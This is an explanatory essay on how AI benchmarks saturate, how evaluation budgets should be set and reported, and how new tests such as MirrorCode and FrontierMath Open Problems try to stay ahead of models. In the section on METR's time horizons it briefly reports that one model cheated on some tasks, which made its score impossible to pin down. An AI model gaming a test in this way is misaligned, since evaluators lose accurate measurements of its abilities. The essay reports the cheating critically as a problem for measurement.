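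Dollar cost matters most to someone deciding which system to buy, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that proxies for it can mislead buyers. A chart from Mixtral's developer used the number of active parameters as a proxy and showed Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B as about equal in cost, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. But dollar prices vary between providers and can change overnight, so a score "at $10" may be impossible to reproduce a year later. Kapoor and colleagues therefore consider it sensible to avoid dollars in scientific comparisons between models. For buyers, they recommend publishing input and output token counts alongside the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate it at current prices.

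Hours matter when someone is waiting for the answer, but they are a poor measure of effort, because a hundred parallel attempts can take no longer than one while using a hundred times as much compute. Brown notes that a single chain of reasoning must proceed step by step, so time eventually limits it. Parallel attempts are faster but use compute less efficiently.

For most benchmarks, it is best to limit tokens and also report the cost in dollars and the time taken. The token limit makes the test repeatable, and the cost and time show whether anyone would want to run the system that way.

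### Whether every budget is arbitrary

One objection is that someone has to choose the budget, and that choice may determine which model scores highest. It can also affect how fast AI seems to improve. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons on its hacking tasks was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million.

Publishing the whole curve removes most of the problem, because readers can look up the score at the budget that matters to them. It needn't cost much more than testing at the highest budget, since an evaluator can record a system's progress during one long run. In its note, METR points out two difficulties. The evaluator needs a cheap way to score unfinished work, and an agent given a week may use its first day differently from one given only a day.

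Evaluators who plot scores against budget still have to choose a largest budget to test. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. A plateau is a good reason to stop, but if the curve is still rising, the last score is only a lower bound, and evaluators should report it as one.

The purpose of a test can also determine the budget. Brown says companies usually use a budget below $100 to test whether a model could help with a catastrophic attack, while a determined state could spend $10 million. A $100 limit is too low for that question, whatever the curve looks like.

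For ordinary use, the value of a correct answer sets the budget. METR's note describes an expenditure-adjusted score, which in the simplest case is the highest value of

s(x) − x / V

where V is what a correct answer is worth and wrong answers do no harm. If a correct answer on the invented benchmark is worth $50, the best choice in the table is Swift at $1 per task, with an adjusted score of 69%. Deep does best at $10, with 55%. If a correct answer is worth $1,000, Deep at $100 per task gets 84% and Swift can't do better than 77%. The right budget differs between the two buyers, but neither has to pick it arbitrarily.

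## The case that new benchmarks can stay ahead, and what they cost

Publishing a budget with each score can keep an old benchmark useful for longer. Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, are more optimistic about making new ones. In a 2026 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham called the present almost a golden age of benchmarking, because there is more to find out as models become more capable. He argues that a task could become a benchmark if someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do it and fails.

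Both accept that models quickly saturate individual benchmarks. Burnham doesn't count that as a failure, because even a benchmark saturated on the day of its release replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement.

### Changing the recipe

In his May 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Burnham writes that one familiar recipe for reasoning benchmarks is obsolete. The recipe is text-only tasks that take an expert several hours at most, are easy to grade and lie within expert human ability. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed this recipe and is now saturated. Burnham recommends giving up at least one of these four features.

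Adding pictures is the cheapest change. Burnham and his colleagues laid out the pieces of an IKEA kit, labelled them, and asked AI systems which step of the manual first used each piece. The best models got about 40% right, while people can do the task in well under half an hour. Every answer can still be checked against an answer key. Burnham thinks one person can make an interesting test of this kind in a week.

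Longer tasks can also stay easy to check. Burnham suggests having models play card games such as Magic: The Gathering many times in a row, because people get good at a game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch AI's EBR-bench already does something similar with a long board game. As of August 2026, models played it fairly well but learned little, if anything, from one game to the next, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

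Benchmarks that give up easy grading have to rely on human judgment. Burnham's example to follow is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs. He would like AI systems to enter short-story contests and submit papers to conferences in the same way.

The remaining option is to set tasks that no human expert can do. These tasks can still be easy to grade if evaluators choose unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, or ask for the best result a system can reach.

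Burnham's recipe is mostly compatible with the claim that every checkable benchmark will saturate, because only the tasks that need human judges fall outside Wei's law. The recipe depends on people making new tests at least as fast as models saturate the old ones.

### Raising the difficulty at will

Adamczewski likes tests that a designer can make much harder without inventing a new kind of task. He and his colleagues worked with METR to build MirrorCode on this idea. The AI has to write a working copy of an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI gives it the program's documentation, some example tests and a version of the program that it can run on any input, but the AI can't go online.

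The copy passes only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of them stay hidden until the final marking, because otherwise the AI could store a table of the right outputs. The marking happens on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the copy can't call it.

The designer makes a task harder by picking a bigger program. The 25 targets range from small command-line utilities to Pkl, a programming language from Apple that Adamczewski puts at roughly 100,000 lines of code. He names the Linux kernel, with tens of millions of lines, as the far end of the scale.

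Adamczewski expected MirrorCode to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. In a comment on the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR researcher says that models seem to have partly saturated it during development. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, while an engineer without AI would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Even the best copies passed only 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so the model technically failed the task.

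At launch, the solve rates were 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. No model solved any of the largest programs. All three models now have stronger successors, so the best current score is probably higher.

MirrorCode suits AI for the reason stated in Wei's law. A model can run the visible tests any number of times, so it can always get a good estimate of its progress. Adamczewski says this lets models keep working through many times as much text as they can hold in memory at once.

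The difficulty also depends on the budget. In the original paper, most attempts had a limit of 1 billion tokens. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. It covers the 15 medium and large programs, each written in two programming languages, with three attempts at each of the 30 tasks. Before the release, Adamczewski's best guess was that more tokens would let models finish programs of about 100,000 lines. A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, and the current seven-day limit would cut such a run short.

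Choosing bigger programs won't keep producing harder tasks forever. The targets are open-source programs, so models have probably seen some of the code in training, and the largest programs tend to be the best known. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had partly memorised. It concludes that memorisation may have helped but doesn't explain most of the results.

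### Unsolved problems that a program can check

For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI asks mathematicians for problems that people have seriously tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. One such problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table in which every entry is +1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. To check a proposed table, a program compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which a laptop can do in seconds. But there are 2^446,224 possible tables, far too many to search one by one.

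Three mathematicians on an editorial board judge how important each problem is, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". As of July 2026, Epoch AI ran each major new model four times on every problem, with up to 1 million output tokens per attempt, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

When evaluators fix the list of problems in advance, the results include failures as well as successes, and both are needed to calculate a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's criticism that people announce the open problems AI solves but not the ones it fails to solve.

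Epoch AI expanded the list to 50 problems at the end of July, according to its *FrontierMath* page. In August, it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a report that credited three people and Claude. It counted another solution, to a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, as human because the mathematicians couldn't separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September, it added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

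Epoch AI has also withdrawn several problems. In two cases, the checker couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. In another, Epoch AI was no longer confident that there was a solution small enough to check. It also dropped the first problem it had announced as solved by AI, a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal.

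Because Epoch AI retires solved problems, the benchmark has no percentage score that could approach a ceiling, but it can still run out of solvable problems. Epoch AI roughly estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are impossible to solve, for example because the object in question doesn't exist. In a set of 50, that would be 5 to 20 problems. As models solve the others, the impossible ones make up a growing share of what is left, until no model can solve any of the remaining problems. The results alone couldn't show whether those problems were impossible or just too hard.

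Mathematics as a whole won't run out of problems soon. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model in 2026 and published full or partial results on 372 of them, leaving more than 90% without a published result. But few open problems have solutions that a short program can check, and those that do are mostly in combinatorics and number theory. Burnham says that the hardest part is coming up with suitable problems, and that AI isn't yet good at suggesting them.

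### Scores with no stated maximum

Another way to go beyond human experts is to ask for the best result instead of a correct answer. AlgoTune measures how much AI can speed up numerical programs. ALE-Bench tests how well it can program solvers for problems with many constraints, and PostTrainBench tests how well it can improve another AI model through further training. A human result may serve as a reference point, but AI can surpass it. Burnham thinks such benchmarks will in some sense always matter, because there will always be resources to use better.

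A test can have a maximum score even if none is stated. Suppose a program takes 60 seconds and no version could take less than two seconds, because reading its data takes that long. No AI could then make it more than 30 times as fast, even if nobody knew about the limit. The best models would all end up tied near a 30-fold speedup, and the test would be saturated in both senses.

Something like this may have happened with the 11 hexagons. If the record side length of 3.9245 is already the smallest possible, the record can't be improved, but nobody is able to tell.

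Scores can also stop distinguishing models long before they reach their limit. If a program's running time varies by 2% between runs, a single run can't show that one version is 1% faster than another. Evaluators can measure smaller differences by repeating the test, but eventually the differences are too small to matter. The first improvement on AlphaEvolve's hexagon packing shortened the side by only about 0.13%. Optimisation tests should last longer than exams because every gain counts towards the score, but some will still saturate.

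### Whether builders can keep up

Pessimists worry about time as well as money. Suppose a team designs a benchmark that models would take 18 months to saturate, and spends the first six months building it, which leaves 12 months of use. If AI progress doubles in speed but building still takes six months, models saturate the benchmark nine months after the design, so it is useful for only three months, a quarter as long.

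Burnham suggests releasing a few of the hardest tasks early and abandoning the project if models solve them. Adamczewski adds that larger teams can write many tasks in parallel, and that AI speeds up the work. When pressed, he guessed that AI made him twice as fast, though he warned that people are bad at judging this. If the team in the example took three months instead of six, it would get six useful months rather than three, which is still only half of the original 12.

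Showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous is harder, because evaluators need a test that the model fails, and the failure has to be relevant to the danger. Burnham is probably right that people will keep finding things AI can't do, but a model that can't follow an IKEA manual may still be able to break into a computer network.

METR's time-horizon tests have already run into this problem. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, could do most of the tasks, so METR could no longer put a useful upper limit on its abilities. The central estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval went up to 60 hours. Longer tasks would help, but the METR researcher who commented on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says they are hard to make, and not only because of the expense.

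Evaluators can use other evidence, such as experiments on how much AI helps people, surveys of experts, or audits by outsiders with access to a company's records. Experiments take months, and the value of surveys and audits depends on whether the public trusts the people involved. If a model becomes dangerous, no accurate test will show that it is safe.

### Whether the experts will run out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the supply of human judgment limits how long evaluators can keep up. In their model, the information in a benchmark is

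B = Σⱼ ωⱼ φ(θⱼ − c)(1 − zⱼ)

where θⱼ is the difficulty of question j, c is the ability of the best models and ωⱼ is the weight of the question. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. If a question is much too easy, every leading model gets it right, and if it is much too hard, they all get it wrong. In both cases the question tells evaluators almost nothing about which model is better. The term zⱼ, between 0 and 1, lowers a question's value if it has leaked into training data or if developers have tuned their models to it.

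As models improve, evaluators have to replace easy questions with harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few people combine deep expertise with an understanding of how AI fails. They argue that ten thousand ordinary annotators can't replace a hundred top experts.

The model assumes the steep rise in cost. The evidence for it comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, and so benefits if clients think such people are scarce. The data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average about 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The gap shows that employers pay more for difficult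 work, but it is too small to show that costs will soon become unmanageable.

Another assumption in the model is that harder questions need better experts. This is true of an exam whose author has to know the answers, but less true of MirrorCode, where a designer can choose a longer program, or of the Hadamard problem, which is easy to state and check although no one knew a solution. Evaluators benefit from the asymmetry of verification too, because they can set problems they couldn't solve themselves. They still need experts to choose problems worth solving, and paying mathematicians is Epoch AI's main cost for Open Problems.

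Researchers are also trying to grade more answers with the same amount of expert time. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes encoding experts' reasoning so that an AI judge can apply it. A leading model agreed with the experts much less without this encoded reasoning, and repeatedly rewriting its prompt didn't close the gap. If such methods work, a benchmark needs the experts' time once instead of for every answer.

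Money may be a bigger obstacle than the number of experts. Adamczewski expects spending on benchmarks to rise with their value, and says a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Esposito and Zhang argue against this kind of reasoning because the team captures only part of the value. If a benchmark costs $2 million and is worth $10 million to the public, but its makers can earn only $1 million from it, they won't build it without outside money.

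Burnham suggests thinking of benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. The companies can afford to fund benchmarks, but relying on their money creates a conflict of interest. Epoch AI sells access to the Open Problems checkers to help pay for the benchmark, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A developer with access to the checkers could use the same programs that grade the benchmark to search for solutions or train its models.

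### What a test costs the evaluator

Writing the tasks is only the first expense. Evaluators often want to know how long a task takes people, or whether people can do it at all. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and, at $300 an hour, cost $960,000 before any model is run.

Human grading can cost much more than producing the answers. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought 30 expert reviewers together for two days. They had at most 50 solutions to mark, ten from each of five systems, so each solution took more than a day of an expert's time on average. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total. A system built on it solved nine for $1,888.

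Human-graded tests are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of AI on executives' decisions, notes that adding newer models gets harder over time because the evaluators lose access to the original experts. New graders would give somewhat different scores, so they might have to mark the old answers again for a fair comparison.

For benchmarks that a program can mark, the main recurring cost is running the models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs (each one attempt at one task) across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). But agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and running everything eight times to measure their reliability would cost about $320,000.

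The same article collects the costs of testing one model or agent on a single benchmark:

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

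Some of these figures come from older models, but they show how widely costs vary with the model, the harness and the kind of work. Evaluators can save money on simple question-and-answer benchmarks by using a small selection of questions, which can rank models almost as well as the full set. On one large collection of these benchmarks, researchers cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in the ranking. For agents, the best comparable method achieves only a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction.

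Running MirrorCode at its current settings could cost far more than anything in the table. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of Epoch AI's preliminary report, puts a run of a billion tokens at about $550. At that price, 90 attempts of up to 10 billion tokens each could cost as much as $495,000 per model, although many attempts will finish well below the limit.

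### Testing at a million dollars per task

A government or a large company might spend $1 million on a single important problem. The direct way to measure what AI could do with that budget is to spend it on every task in a benchmark. But at $1 million each, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs would cost almost $22 billion.

At $1 million per problem, even a small benchmark would be too expensive for most evaluators. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem with a budget of $300, so a full test costs about $20,000. Raising that budget to $1 million would increase the cost to as much as $68 million, and the evaluator would have to pay again for each new model. Most of the money would probably be spent on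 failed attempts.

With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and it solved three more. Each of those solutions cost between $363 and $1,384. All the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

Failures in a few cheap attempts are weak evidence of what a model could do with a million dollars. Suppose each $300 attempt by Astra has an independent 0.1% chance of proving a certain theorem. Four attempts would all fail 99.6% of the time. A million dollars pays for about 3,333 attempts, and since Lean can identify a correct proof, the chance of at least one success would be about 96%. An evaluator who saw only the four failures couldn't distinguish this theorem from one that Astra would never prove.

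Cheap runs are much better at predicting an average score over many tasks. If a model solves 20% of a large benchmark at $1 per task, 30% at $10 and 40% at $100, then 50% is a reasonable guess for $1,000. The evaluator can check the guess by running 20 random tasks at that budget, for $20,000. With so few tasks, the result could easily be off by 20 percentage points, but it would reveal a complete plateau or a very sharp rise.

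Such a forecast can't replace an expensive run when one success matters more than the average, as it does for a famous conjecture or a dangerous cyberattack. It also becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the tested budgets. In Epoch AI's list of open questions, Burnham writes that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, meaning each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same amount to the score. Like AISI, he suggests that the gains may last longer where a model can check its own progress. No one knows the best way to use so much computing power, so a forecast based on one agent thinking for longer may be too low if a team of agents, or a harness that nobody has built yet, would achieve more on the same budget.

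## How many benchmarks have saturated, and how fast

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Akhtar and colleagues surveyed 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 already showed high or very high saturation. The count is the same in their February 2026 preprint and in the version that later appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

Most of the benchmarks in the sample came from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark from those reports qualified only if it was used in at least five of them, was text-only and had a leaderboard with enough recent models. Twenty-three researchers then recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and who wrote its questions.

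The saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by SE, the standard error of that gap, which is the square root in the study's test for ties:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if S is at least 0.7 and very high at 0.9 or above. Fourteen of the 29 benchmarks are in the very high band. On MATH-500, for instance, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and S about 0.92.

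The index measures how close the leading models' scores are to each other, not how close they are to the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues attribute to stagnation. A benchmark can also be almost solved and have a low index. If the leader scores 97% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth model scores 90%, the index is about 0.02. Wei's law is about what the best model can solve, so the figure of 29 is not a count of the law's successes.

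The figure also depends on the study's use of the square root of the number of questions. With all 500 questions counted, the index of MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low. In a test added to the ICML version, using the full number of questions left the ranking of the benchmarks much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the study's five bands. The study is therefore a better guide to how benchmarks rank by saturation than to how many have saturated.

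The ICML version also loosens the definition of saturation. It requires only that any further improvement be too small to detect, whereas the February version required that further improvement be impossible.

### What goes with saturation

Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the past two years, 42.9% have high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend isn't statistically significant, but age was still one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the properties together.

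The other was size, with larger test sets showing less saturation. Part of this follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. If a benchmark has an index of 0.7 and its makers give it 16 times as many questions, the index falls to 0.24 even if every model's score stays the same. Adding questions lets a test detect smaller differences between models, but it doesn't make the questions harder.

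Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. But the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so the effects of age and authorship are hard to separate in a sample of 60.

Hiding the test data made no clear difference to whether a benchmark saturated. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that models' scores converge once developers know what kind of questions to expect, which fits Wei's argument that developers can train on similar tasks. But only eight of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own didn't matter much either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49.

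### Four score histories

The survey is a snapshot, mostly of models from 2025. The histories of four well-known tests show how fast scores have moved:

| Test | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 38.8% (GPT-4, 2023) | 87.7% (Grok 4, 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026); 74.2% with tools (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath | 9% on tiers 1–3 (o1, December 2024) | 27% on tiers 1–3 (GPT-5, August 2025); 98% on tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
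| METR's time horizon | 4 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026); about a work week (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |

GPQA went from a hard test to a saturated one in about two and a half years. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.8. By May 2026, Burnham was calling the benchmark saturated.

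The first and last scores on Humanity's Last Exam aren't quite comparable. Its makers reported the 8% in the original paper, while Anthropic let Claude Fable 5.2 use tools to reach 74.2%. The April figure comes from Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, who expected models to begin saturating the exam in a year or two. Some of the answer keys are wrong, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement is left. The makers have since released a smaller, refined version, HLE-Diamond. Fable 5.2 leads on it and GPT-6.2 Astra is second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

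FrontierMath saturated fastest. In August 2025, GPT-5 failed almost three-quarters of the problems in the three easier tiers. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a revised version of tier 4, the hardest.

METR's test measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The result is a length of time, so it can't approach 100% as a percentage score can. To estimate it, METR runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the expert needs, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

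METR ran short of hard tasks early in 2026. It released an expanded set in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* already described the set as "now nearly saturated". METR estimated that 19 of the tasks took people more than eight hours. Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimated time horizon to eight or 20 hours.

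In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new set includes much longer tasks, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of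 more than about 40, as she recalls in the same essay. A work week is about 40 hours, so progress was near the top of her range.

The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

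### Why scores often follow an S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if models improve at a constant rate, because many benchmarks have a lot of medium-difficulty tasks and few that are very easy or very hard. If task difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a steadily improving model's score rises fastest when the model starts solving the tasks in the middle, and slowly at either end.

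Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 tasks. The median task takes an expert four hours, and one standard deviation is a factor of four, so about two-thirds of the tasks take between one and 16 hours. Suppose the best model solves every task up to a certain length and fails all longer ones, and that this length doubles every four months:

| Month | Longest task solved | Tasks solved | Gain in eight months |
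|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 23 | |
| 8 | 1 hour | 159 | 136 |
| 16 | 4 hours | 500 | 341 |
| 24 | 16 hours | 841 | 341 |
| 32 | 64 hours | 977 | 136 |
| 40 | 256 hours | 999 | 22 |

The longest task solved quadruples in every row. Someone who saw only the scores might think progress had nearly stopped after month 32, or that the benchmark was out of reach at month 0.

MMLU scores have leveled off. According to Lee, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. Errors in the questions limit scores to about 93%, so the last few points are almost useless for measuring how fast models were improving.

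The spread of task difficulty largely determines how long a benchmark lasts. If one standard deviation in the example were a factor of two, the best model would go from solving 23 tasks to solving 977 in 16 months instead of 32. A benchmark with only graduate-level questions can therefore saturate quickly once models reach that level. METR's tasks ranged from a few seconds to about 30 hours, which is one reason METR could use them to measure models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6.

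Epoch AI uses a similar curve to compare models that took different tests:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer together in difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K's grade-school problems in 2023 but only 1% of a set of practice problems for the AIME competition. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 91% of the AIME set and 27% of FrontierMath.

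AI capability has risen faster since GPT-5. On Epoch AI's scale, it went from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 about 13 months later, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The rate was about 0.8 points a month before GPT-5 and 1.2 after it. If the faster rate continues, new benchmarks will saturate in less time than old ones with the same spread of difficulty did.

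How long a task takes a person is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

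### What the record can prove

Popular benchmarks would probably show a lot of saturation even if Wei's law were false, because the ones that become popular are mostly ones that models were about to start solving. The survey and the four histories are therefore not strong evidence for the law. Builders look for tasks that current models mostly fail but might soon solve. There is little reason to publish a benchmark if every model already scores 95% on it, and developers have little reason to report one where every model scores zero for years.

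Checkable tasks chosen in another way can give a very different result. GPT-6 Astra has solved only five of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. That set is biased in the other direction, since it contains only problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Neither success rate is a good estimate for checkable tasks in general.

The record also lacks a good comparison group. To show that benchmarks saturate because their answers are easy to check, researchers would need to follow equally difficult tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR found that its agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. This fits the law, but it could also mean that the automatic scoring missed faults in the work.

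The survey also can't show what happens to benchmarks that developers ignore. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between a benchmark's citations and its saturation after accounting for age. But developers had used most of the sampled benchmarks in at least five reports, so there were few obscure ones to compare.

The 31 benchmarks without high saturation aren't strong evidence against the law either. Some were young. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, had an index of only 0.22 in the survey, and models have improved a lot on it since. But age can't explain most of the 31. If every benchmark became highly saturated by the survey's measure within five years, nearly all of the oldest ones would have, but only 54.5% had.

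Some old benchmarks may have a low index because their leaderboards are out of date. Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because the scores had stopped improving. When companies lose interest in a benchmark, its leaderboard may end up with one strong recent model and four much weaker ones, and that gap lowers the index even if the best model is near the ceiling. To find out how many of the 31 are still hard, someone would have to run current models on all of them and compare the best scores with the true ceilings.

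## Whether an answer that can be checked can always be found

If a task has an answer and the solver can run a perfect checker, trying every possible answer will eventually find a correct one. A computer can list all texts in order of length and run the checker on each one. Every packing of hexagons, every program and every Lean proof is somewhere on that list. With no limit on time, then, Wei's law is true and doesn't depend on AI.

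The solver needs access to the checker, which a student in a history exam doesn't have. A right answer also has to exist. If there are endless candidates and none is right, the search never stops, and nobody can tell along the way whether the next candidate will be right. This can happen even in mathematics, where some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms.

### Levin's universal search

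In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search that goes through programs instead of answers. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains a simple version. The computer runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The checker tests each answer a program produces, and the search stops at the first one that passes.

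In Levin's own version, a program that is l bits long gets a fraction 2^−l of the computing time. If that program can solve the task, the whole search takes at most

2^l × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer)

This holds for every program that solves the task, including the fastest one, even if nobody has discovered it. For a given kind of task, Levin's search is therefore as fast as the best possible method, apart from the constant factor 2^l.

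That factor makes the search useless for most purposes. A 100-bit program is about 12 characters long, but 2^100 is about 10^30. If the program runs in one second, the search could take up to about 4 × 10^22 years. A better schedule can't remove the problem in general. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that the slowdown must grow faster than any fixed power of the program's length unless P = NP, an open question explained below.

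Knowledge of the subject can speed up the search. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber gave short codes to programs built from a few powerful instructions suited to the task, so that the search reached them early. A language model can do something similar on a much larger scale. Suppose a useful program is 10,000 bits long, but a model writes it once in every 1,000 attempts. A search that uses the model will need about 1,000 attempts, while Levin's search would be slowed by a factor of 2^10,000. AI helps with a checkable task largely by trying the candidates in a better order.

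### What a budget rules out

Without a good order in which to try possible answers, even a large budget can be too small. A 128-bit encryption key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. Someone who has a message in both plain and encrypted form can test a key almost instantly. But a machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would take almost 11 trillion years to try them all, about 800 times the age of the universe. On average, it would find the key halfway through.

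A billion of these machines would still need about 11,000 years. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so spending a thousand times as much only makes up for about ten bits. For a task like this, saying that AI will solve it eventually is different from saying that AI will solve it on a budget someone could afford.

The calculation assumes that nobody has a better method than trying the keys one by one. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s to find out whether some checkable problems have no fast method of solution.

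### P versus NP

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow illustrates the question with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. But if Facebook has three billion users, there are more than 10^2,200 possible groups, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

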